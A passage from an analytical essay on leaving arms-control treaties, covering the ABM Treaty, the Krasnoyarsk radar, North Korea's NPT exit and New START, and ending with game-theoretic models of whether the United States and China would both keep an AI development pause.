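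The cooperative reading is that the treaty stopped a wasteful race that neither side could win. President Johnson first proposed limits in the 1960s because he feared an expensive competition, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to convince the Soviet Union that further racing was futile. Under Nixon, the secretary of state, William Rogers, and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, still held this view. Former Pentagon official Eric Edelman argues in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, that Nixon wanted to limit the competition largely because the Vietnam War was draining American resources.

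In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". He thought a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate. He and Nixon also saw the American missile defence programme as a bargaining chip. In April 1970 they offered to limit each side to defending its capital. They may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them get Congress to approve more sites. Instead the Soviet delegation was interested, which made it harder to ask Congress for more.

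The documents support Maurer's account of Laird and Packard, but they do not show that the American government as a whole signed the treaty planning to leave it. The competitive reading also assumes that the treaty held back a Soviet programme. The CIA's 1970 report suggests that Moscow was already losing interest in a larger system, so the treaty may have prevented less Soviet building than Laird feared. The cooperative reading does not explain why both countries kept adding warheads throughout the 1970s, even though the treaty had removed one reason for doing so.

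A later study by Maurer, summarised in NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, proposes rules for competitive arms control. The first is that Washington should not limit technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. The ABM Treaty broke this rule if Laird was right about American technology. Laird accepted the treaty because the lead was worth little while Congress would not pay to use it, and he expected that to change.

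### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite first spotted a ten-storey radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Work had been going on for several years, and American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union must have planned the radar at least five years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of the country, facing outward. This one stood more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, according to the press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

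The Reagan administration called the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" a violation of the treaty in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985. Some American experts thought it could direct interceptors against warheads aimed at Soviet missile fields, which would have made it part of a secret Soviet plan to break out of the treaty. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

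Both explanations were wrong. A CIA report of June 1986 concluded that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. That December, Vitaly Katayev, an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, acknowledged in an internal memo that the radar violated the treaty. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) published the memo and traced what followed. The CIA report remained secret until 2000, so the United States kept making its charge in public and the Soviet Union kept denying it, though each government had reason to doubt its own position.

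In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, took members of Congress and journalists to the radar site, where the visitors took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Mikhail Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz said the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling. Soviet ministers later offered to take the radar down if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

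In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar an "open violation" of the treaty and compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman calls a similar claim in the speech dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo about bargaining over the radar two years earlier.

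American analysts took several years to find the radar, although it was the size of a tower block. Yet they expected it to start working only in 1987, four years after they found it, so the United States would have had a long time to respond even if they had been right about its purpose. The radar rule worked because it limited the part of a breakout that takes longest. Satellites could not reveal the motive, however. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty to save money on a warning system, but for six years it looked like a state preparing to leave.

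### Research kept exit possible for both sides

In March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. The treaty banned testing space-based systems. In October 1985 the administration announced a new interpretation under which much of this testing would be legal.

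The dispute was over the word "currently" in Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The traditional, narrow reading treated those parts as examples, so the ban on testing in space covered lasers and anything else that did the same job. Under the new reading, the treaty limited the 1972 technologies and allowed testing of future ones. Reagan explained that as SDI progressed, the narrow reading "could interfere with and set us back". Several of the treaty's American negotiators rejected his reading, and the Clinton administration restored the old one in 1993.

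Reinterpretation would have given the stronger side much of the benefit of exit without a notice period. It had little effect, because the new defences were too immature to test or deploy. But the treaty allowed spending on them, so the research programme could grow until someone wanted to use it.

The Soviet Union kept its own strategic defence programme going, and Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the work had barely slowed after 1972. That may be true, but the results were poor. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that two Soviet lasers at the Sary Shagan test range could attack satellites. In February 1987 the Central Committee refused to let Americans see the range, after its staff warned that visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. This is another case of a state refusing inspection to hide its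 weakness, as Coe and Vaynman describe. When Americans did visit in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers no stronger than ordinary industrial ones and called the place "sort of a relic".

Fifteen years of permitted research had therefore widened the American lead. Soviet engineers did better with ways of getting past a defence, which the treaty did not limit. In the 1980s they began work on a warhead that glides and manoeuvres instead of falling along a predictable path, and Russia later turned it into a weapon.

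### Notice in December 2001

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia took its place in the treaty with far less money for a new arms race. In August 1998 North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a defence against a few missiles, and Russia refused.

President George W. Bush came to office in 2001 determined to change the treaty or leave it. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said the treaty was so restrictive that almost any test not based on the ground would violate it. The Pentagon wanted to use radars built for other purposes in its missile defence tests, which Article VI forbade, and to put interceptors in Alaska. Russia showed no interest in leaving the treaty jointly.

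Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either party withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and describe the events. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* discusses the view that each state judges its own interests under such a clause but must do so in good faith.

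The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. In its diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It cited as extraordinary events that states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they would use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, linked the decision to the attacks of 11 September.

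The stated reasons were real but incomplete. The September 11 attackers had used airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. Bush's advisers had named Iraq and North Korea as future threats, but Iraq never built an intercontinental missile and North Korea first tested one in 2017. The withdrawal note left out the improvement in American technology, which would hardly have counted as an extraordinary event. Yet by the late 1990s many of the treaty's critics thought the new systems were ready for serious testing, and Maurer sees the exit as the natural culmination of what Laird and Packard had planned.

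Whether the exit was opportunistic depends on how much the treaty had helped the United States get ahead. The treaty gave Americans time for research while the Soviet system stayed small. But the collapse of the Soviet Union did far more to widen the gap, and would have happened without the treaty. The officials who withdrew in 2001 were also not the ones who had signed, and the option to withdraw, which Laird's side put into the text in 1972, was meant for a rivalry that had since ended.

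### How did Russia respond?

President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long had "effective means to overcome missile defense" (PBS, 2001). He also told the Financial Times that Russia would have considered amendments but the Americans had offered nothing specific, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*. This seems to conflict with Russia's refusal to amend the treaty for Clinton, though Putin may have become more flexible once he saw that Bush would withdraw.

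Bush softened the exit by promising to cut American long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. In May 2002, during the notice period, he and Putin signed a treaty with that limit. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June, and the United States then broke ground for new silos at Fort Greely in Alaska.

The next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles carrying several warheads. Such missiles are a cheap way to overwhelm a defence. START II had never entered into force and Russia had its own reasons to keep the missiles, so the United States lost less than it might appear. But Russia's parliament had tied its approval of START II to the ABM Treaty, so the American exit gave Moscow a justification for abandoning it.

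The larger response came 16 years later, in March 2018, when Putin presented a set of new weapons and said that Russia had developed them because the United States had left the treaty. They included the manoeuvring glide weapon, a heavy missile that can approach over the South Pole, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Each avoids the interceptors in Alaska in some way. Work on the glide weapon began in the Soviet era, so the American exit was not the only cause, though it may have kept the work funded.

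### Did the leader gain?

The United States now has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests, in which the crews knew roughly what was coming. Even if every one hit, they could stop only 44 warheads. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced the earlier limits, Russia could deploy 1,550. The main thing the United States gained by leaving the ABM Treaty is a defence that might stop a few North Korean missiles.

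Since leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States has deployed fewer ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles than the treaty allowed. The treaty let each side have 100 at a single site, but banned sea-based systems and any defence of the whole country. In November 2020 an interceptor fired from an American ship destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile, a test the treaty would have forbidden. The United States therefore gained mainly the freedom to choose where to place its defences and what to test. An amended treaty might have allowed most of this, if Russia had agreed to one.

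The system's small size also helps explain why leaving the treaty did the United States so little harm at first. Russia did not need to race because 44 interceptors could not threaten its deterrent. In the illustrative model, by contrast, a few months alone with the new technology bring a lasting advantage. A missile defence can take decades to mature, and the rival can respond with extra warheads or new routes of attack instead of building its own missile defence.

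American plans have since become more ambitious. In January 2025 Trump ordered a defence against attacks by major powers as well as smaller states, including interceptors in space. In May he put the cost of the project, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion and said it would be working in about three years. The administration's budget for 2026 included about $25 billion for it, most of which Congress provided in July 2025.

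The Congressional Budget Office had estimated in May that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, for a system meant to stop only one or two North Korean missiles. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment, and a country needs a great many to have enough in range. A 2025 study by the American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors.

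An attacker can defeat such a system more cheaply by launching more missiles at once. New START, which limited how many Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026. If Golden Dome grew large enough to worry Moscow, Russia could respond by adding warheads to its existing missiles.

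## What does leaving a treaty cost the state that leaves?

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully usually loses some standing and some future agreements with the countries it left behind, but little in material terms. North Korea faced much heavier penalties after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though mostly for testing nuclear weapons, and it kept the weapons. In the illustrative model, where the whole prize is worth 100, the laggard breaks out of the cap after a year unless the penalty for doing so is above 10.75.

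### How often do states leave, and why?

Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004 for treaties with more than two parties. From 1975 on, a state left such a treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member, so a few unpopular treaties probably account for many of the exits.

Many exits are routine. Governments clear out obsolete treaties or leave an old agreement when they join its replacement. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes several motives for more contentious exits. Some states want to reject a rule or rebuke an institution, as three Caribbean countries did in the late 1990s after international rulings had in effect abolished their death penalties. Others want bargaining power. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s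 to press for changes, and later rejoined both.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) argues that bargaining also explains most withdrawals from international organisations. It counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. States carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that leave come back. Declining states are more likely to withdraw because their bargaining position will only get worse, while rising states do better to wait. Japan fits this pattern, since it left the naval treaties when its relative strength was near its peak. A laggard that is still closing the gap has the same reason to stay as a rising state.

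*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that when a state leaves an international organization, its political risk ratings and investor confidence worsen, and it becomes less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Material losses are limited, partly because states choose when to leave. Those that would lose most tend to stay, so the observed losses probably understate what the average member would lose by leaving.

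### Who holds it against the leaver?

Leaving a treaty could make every government more cautious about dealing with the state that leaves, by showing that its promises are unreliable. Or it could mainly damage relations with the other members, who made commitments alongside that state and must deal with the consequences of its exit. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tested these two ideas against each other.

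Schmidt collected all 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations from 1945 to 2010 that had at least one ratification. These treaties had 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals. In 572 of the withdrawals, one state left while others remained bound. Schmidt studied the 222 that were the first such exit from their treaty, because one exit can prompt others.

Schmidt measured a state's cooperation with the leaver as the number of treaties it ratified each year that already included the leaver. The study compares how much this number fell among members of the abandoned treaty and among non-members matched on earlier cooperation with the leaver, trade, power, level of democracy and other factors. If members' ratifications fell by 10 per cent after an exit and matched non-members' fell by 2 per cent, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 8 per cent.

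Leaving a treaty reduced ratifications by an estimated 7.9 per cent over the next seven years. The reduction was 5.3 per cent after one year and peaked at 9.8 per cent after four. For a typical treaty with 25 remaining members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not significantly change their behaviour, although withdrawals are public and they could draw the same conclusions about the leaver's reliability.

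In Schmidt's main analysis, members' cooperation did not fall before the exit, which makes it less likely that deteriorating relations caused both the exit and the loss of cooperation. Schmidt checked this by treating each exit as if it had happened a few years earlier. A change of leader in the departing state did not reduce the damage.

The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least 20 members. When a state left a security or economic treaty, which directly harms the other members, the damage also spread to cooperation on other subjects. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had less effect on security and economic cooperation.

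These findings are in some tension with the loss of Security Council seats, since all UN members vote in those elections. Both could be true if large organisations include most of the voting states. Investors may also judge a government differently from how other governments do.

The study offers little direct evidence about agreements between two rivals. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and Schmidt excluded two-party treaties and found no statistically significant effect for treaties with fewer than 19 members. Almost all the exits were also lawful, and other states would probably react more harshly to a secret breakout. Still, if the same pattern held between two rivals, leaving would damage the state's relations with its rival, which it may no longer value if it hopes to win a decisive race. Third countries, whose trade and support it would still want, would hardly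 react.

The remaining members can also respond together. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that exit pushes them to reform the treaty so that cooperation continues, as the naval powers did in 1936 after Japan walked out.

### France and NATO

Schmidt illustrates the theory with France, which withdrew in March 1966 from NATO's status of forces agreement, the legal basis for allied troops on French soil. President Charles de Gaulle had talked of leaving NATO since 1958, so the allies were not surprised and had begun preparing in 1965. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated that leaving France would cost $175 million to $275 million.

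President Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, but they were angry. When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops had to leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. American and West German officials then sought harsh terms for keeping French troops in Germany. Britain used the quarrel to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used France's isolation to help complete a round of trade talks.

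The other NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France relative to non-members for about three years, but the gap had closed by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death. The Soviet Union saw an opportunity, and its ambassador said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. France's penalty was therefore brief. The allies blamed de Gaulle personally and expected to outlast him, and France had remained in the alliance itself.

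Leaders may also lose support at home. Levin and Kobayashi (2022), in *The art of uncommitment*, conclude that leaving an alliance in peacetime would often hurt American leaders politically, especially if the public sees the allies as loyal or experts oppose the decision. This depends on what the public already believes. By 1934 the Japanese navy had turned public opinion against the naval treaties, so a Japanese government would have lost support by staying in them.

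### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the clearest case of a laggard that joined an agreement, worked on the forbidden technology as a member and then left. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty did not slow the leader, so North Korea could not gain from it as the laggard gains from the cap. Membership could still offer it aid, cover and time.

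North Korea began building a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1979. It joined the treaty on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union required this before it would supply nuclear power stations (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The power stations were never supplied. Nautilus Institute's *Policy Forum 10-055* attributes this to the collapse of the Soviet Union, while Brookings' *North Korea a rogue state outside the NPT fold* adds that North Korea fell behind on its payments.

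The treaty gave new members 18 months to accept inspections. North Korea took more than six years, until April 1992. In that time, according to the IAEA, North Korea started up the Yongbyon reactor and began building a large plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors soon found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

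On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after reaching an agreement with the United States. In 1994 it removed the fuel from a reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the fuel had yielded. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site, but that October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and plutonium plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors.

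The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea lifted the freeze and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty with immediate effect.

North Korea justified leaving with one day's warning by counting the notice period it had suspended in 1993, which had only one day left, according to the Acronym Institute. Under the treaty's three-month rule, the exit would have taken effect on 10 April 2003, but that date passed with little reaction. In its own view, North Korea had therefore had the right to leave with one day's warning for almost ten years. It restarted the reactor in February 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October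 2006, less than four years after leaving.

Whether membership helped North Korea's weapons programme is contested. An analysis for the Istituto Affari Internazionali, an Italian research institute, cites a 2004 UN panel's warning that states might use treaties as cover for secret weapons work. The six years without inspections support this view. North Korea also used the threat of leaving to obtain fuel oil, which it could not have done as an outsider.

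*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues instead that membership exposed North Korea's programme. Inspections found evidence of undeclared plutonium, which led to UN action and the freeze. North Korea had also begun the reactor before it joined, and it never got the power stations for which it had reportedly signed. It stopped work on two much larger reactors under the freeze and never finished them.

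The second view is stronger for plutonium after 1994, because the freeze kept North Korea from producing more of it for eight years. Before 1992, membership probably had little effect on the programme, since an outsider would have faced no inspections either. North Korea gained mainly bargaining power, and perhaps time, because a member that was still negotiating was harder to attack.

### What has North Korea paid?

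The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions when North Korea left the treaty. The first came in October 2006, a few days after its first nuclear test. The severe sanctions followed in 2016 and 2017, when North Korea was testing larger bombs and long-range missiles. These sanctions banned most of its exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its oil imports. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018.

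These sanctions punished North Korea more for its weapons than for leaving the treaty, and they have become harder to enforce. Russia blocked the final declaration of the NPT's 2022 review conference, which would have condemned North Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal*. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions and signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea. North Korea now has an estimated 50 warheads.

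India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and they faced much lighter penalties for their weapons. The United States sanctioned both after their tests in 1998 but lifted most of those sanctions in 2001, when it needed their help after the 11 September attacks. This suggests that breaking a treaty commitment brings heavier penalties than never making one, though Washington's wish for good relations with both countries probably mattered more.

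### Suspension as partial exit

A state can also stop carrying out part of a treaty without leaving it. Russia did this with New START. The treaty took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. In 2021, Russia and the United States extended it for the full five.

On 21 February 2023, almost a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. The treaty allowed withdrawal but had no clause for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Russia said it would still respect the limit on deployed warheads, but it stopped exchanging data on its forces and refused to resume inspections, which had been on hold since the start of the pandemic in 2020.

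The United States responded in 2023 by ending its own data sharing and barring Russian inspectors, but it did not exceed the limits. Russia had therefore escaped inspection while the United States remained bound by the limits. The Americans probably lost more information than the Russians, because the US government publishes far more about its forces. American officials later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but could not be sure.

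If Russia had fully withdrawn, the United States would have been free to add warheads, and Russia would have been blamed for ending the treaty. Suspending the treaty brought Russia few additional penalties, partly because Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions over Ukraine. A state has less to lose by breaking another agreement when its rivals are already punishing it.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Because it ran out, neither government had to give notice or justify an exit.

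### How large is the penalty when the prize is decisive?

Few countries have faced harsher sanctions than North Korea, so its losses give a rough upper range for the damage sanctions can do. Suppose a laggard breaks out of the cap at month 12, when the gain is 10.75 per cent, and sanctions permanently shrink its economy by 7.5 per cent. The sanctions would deter it only if it valued the prize at less than about 70 per cent of its national income every year (7.5 divided by 0.1075). If it could wait until month 24, when the gain is 34.75 per cent, they would deter it only if it valued the prize at less than about 22 per cent.

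A merely useful technology might be worth less to a government than either of these thresholds, but one that brought lasting dominance would probably be worth more than at least the lower one, especially if the government feared what its rival would do with the same power.

This calculation also assumes that the laggard suffers the penalty even if it wins. A state with a decisive advantage might be able to make others lift their sanctions. If the laggard suffers the penalty only when it loses the race, the penalty has to be much larger to deter it. A breakout at month 12 has a 36 per cent chance (0.80 × 0.45) of ending in a lost race without a catastrophe, so the penalty would have to be about 30 (10.75 / 0.36).

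| Breakout at | Penalty needed if the laggard always pays | Penalty needed if it pays only when it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 10.75 | about 30 |
| Month 24 | 34.75 | about 290 |

At month 24 the laggard has an 85 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so the penalty would have to be worth almost three times the prize, which is more severe than any real sanctions could be.

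Delay weakens the penalty further. The UN first imposed sanctions on North Korea almost four years after its exit, and the harshest came more than ten years after, while the laggard in the model needs only seven months alone. A large economy would also be harder to punish than North Korea, because the countries imposing sanctions would lose more trade. In a race for a decisive prize, the ordinary penalties for leaving a treaty are therefore likely to be too small and too late to deter a laggard that expects to win.

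## Would a leader and a laggard in AI both sign a pause?

Both governments could sign a pause out of self-interest if each believed that losing control of advanced AI would be several times as bad as winning the race would be good. If they fear losing control less than that, at least one side may do better by refusing, and the published models differ on which. In one, the leader is reluctant because it would give up a likely victory, while in another the laggard is reluctant because its best chance of winning comes when the leader slows down.

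### How far behind is China?

American companies make the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies come second. In April 2026 CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

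In the newest estimate, from 27 November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed cites export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's output). Seven weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

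Both reports could be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Between January and May 2026, models that anyone can download trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. That gap was only about 5 per cent of a top score of around 150, but it represented a lag of four months.

The measured lag also depends on the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals, so two rivals rarely have models with equal scores to compare. Suppose the leader's models scored 145 in January and 155 in June, and the laggard releases one that scores 150 in September. The lag is three months if measured from the June model and eight months if measured from the January one. Drawing a line between the leader's two scores gives a lag of about five and a half months.

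These counts all measure calendar lags between released models. They do not show how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped, or what either side has kept secret. They also do not translate into odds of winning, which the models of a pause need as an input.

### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state chooses once whether to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, with ruinous results for both. A pausing state is slower but can still win, and if it does, there is no such danger. A pause in this model is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a complete halt.

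The states' choices depend on four variables. The capability gap, an index rather than a number of months, sets the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The cost of lost control is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so 2 means twice as bad as winning is good. Technological uncertainty measures how weakly the current lead determines the winner.

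The combinations of these variables produce four "worlds":

| World | What the leader does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the leader to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Safe Harmony occurs only when the cost of losing control is very high. Preemption occurs when that cost is low, and it is most common when the rivals are nearly level. Between close rivals, Trust occurs at intermediate costs, where both would prefer a mutual pause but fear being the only one to stop. With even odds, a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), Trust occurs at costs between about 1.6 and 8.9 under the formulas.

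Subversion appears when one side is well ahead. The leader will probably win anyway, so it would rather win safely. The laggard will probably lose if both are careful, and the leader's caution gives it an opening. Let *P* be the leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *W* the winner's advantage, *C* the cost of lost control, and *s* the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 0.85. Let *B* be (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty. Subversion occurs when

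*sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1 ≤ *C* < *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*P*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Above the left-hand value, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. Below the right-hand value, the laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses. For a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning, a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty, Subversion covers costs from about 1.0 to 3.7. The payoffs at a cost of 2 are as follows (the leader's first):

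| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| **Leader races** | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

A laggard that races against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. The extra danger reduces the value of a win from 1 to 0.55, but the laggard still gains. The leader could race too and restore its 90 per cent chance, but it would face most of the danger itself, so it does better by staying paused.

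The laggard gains only 0.08 by racing, while the leader loses 0.33. The leader could therefore offer the laggard part of the prize to stay paused, and both would be better off. Roussel and colleagues do not include such payments in their model, and the commitment problem would apply to the payments too.

### What does the 15 per cent drive?

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. They also use this number to set how much speed a state gains by racing. When uncertainty is low, racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5 if the number is 15 per cent, and by about 20 if it is 30 per cent. They justify the link by treating safety as a tax on capability, which is reasonable, but the surveys measure only the danger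 and are not evidence for the size of the speed gain.

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

| Assumption | Costs at which the leader pauses and the laggard races |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Twice the uncertainty, with the same capability gap | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 0.2 to 6.1 |
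| Racing carries a 30% risk | None |

Subversion disappears once the risk exceeds about 25 per cent. Here, a more dangerous race makes the leader less willing to pause alone, though one might expect the opposite, because a racing laggard would overtake it too easily. Subversion might cover a different range if the danger and the speed gain were separate numbers.

The laggard also may not be racing for this prize. In written testimony to a U.S. House committee in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors, not to build human-level general AI. A laggard that expected to keep 70 per cent of the prize after losing would join the leader's pause at any cost above about 0.4. A decisive race is much easier to stop if only one side is running it, though a leader would hesitate to rely on a rival's stated aims.

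Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have seen the danger as increasingly serious since 2023, citing open letters, polls and new safety institutes. These show concern, but a state can be worried and still race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's summary for general readers, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

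### When the leader is the reluctant side

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has computed or block what the rules forbid. They ask when two powers would keep an agreement that rests on such chips. Neither gains by breaking it if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

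U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where staying in the agreement is worth 1 and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the side that defects first wins.

The authors suggest 1.5 for the value of winning. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. They set the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, partly because the median respondent in a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least 5 per cent to outcomes as bad as human extinction. With 1.5 and 10 per cent, the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is higher than 1 − 1/U(W), which is a third here,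 the agreement holds whatever the odds. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from the condition.)

Aarne and Petrie apply the same condition to joining the agreement, but the leader starts with better odds of winning. They argue that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race may still join. With their example values, which are 1.5 for the value of winning and 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe, it would narrowly refuse, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is above 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or the value of winning below about 1.4.

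If the leader still refuses, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard offer concessions. With a 20 per cent chance of winning, the laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, compared with 1 from an equal agreement. If it gave up a tenth of its share, the leader would get 1.1 and would sign, while the laggard would keep 0.9. The laggard could concede much more than this and still do better than in a race.

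In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader might have to pay the laggard, while in Aarne and Petrie's analysis the laggard pays the leader. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about the prize. Roussel and colleagues assume that the contest continues under a pause and the laggard's chance of winning stays at 10 per cent. Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement preserves the balance of power and both sides share the benefits equally, which is closer to an agreement that settles how to share the benefits. A temporary pause with a restart date is closer to Roussel and colleagues' model, so the laggard may be harder to persuade than Aarne and Petrie's analysis suggests.

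Aarne and Petrie note that one of the model's simplifications favours the agreement. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI, so racing is less bad for the loser than the model assumes, and defecting may be more tempting when the risk of catastrophe is low.

### A race between equals

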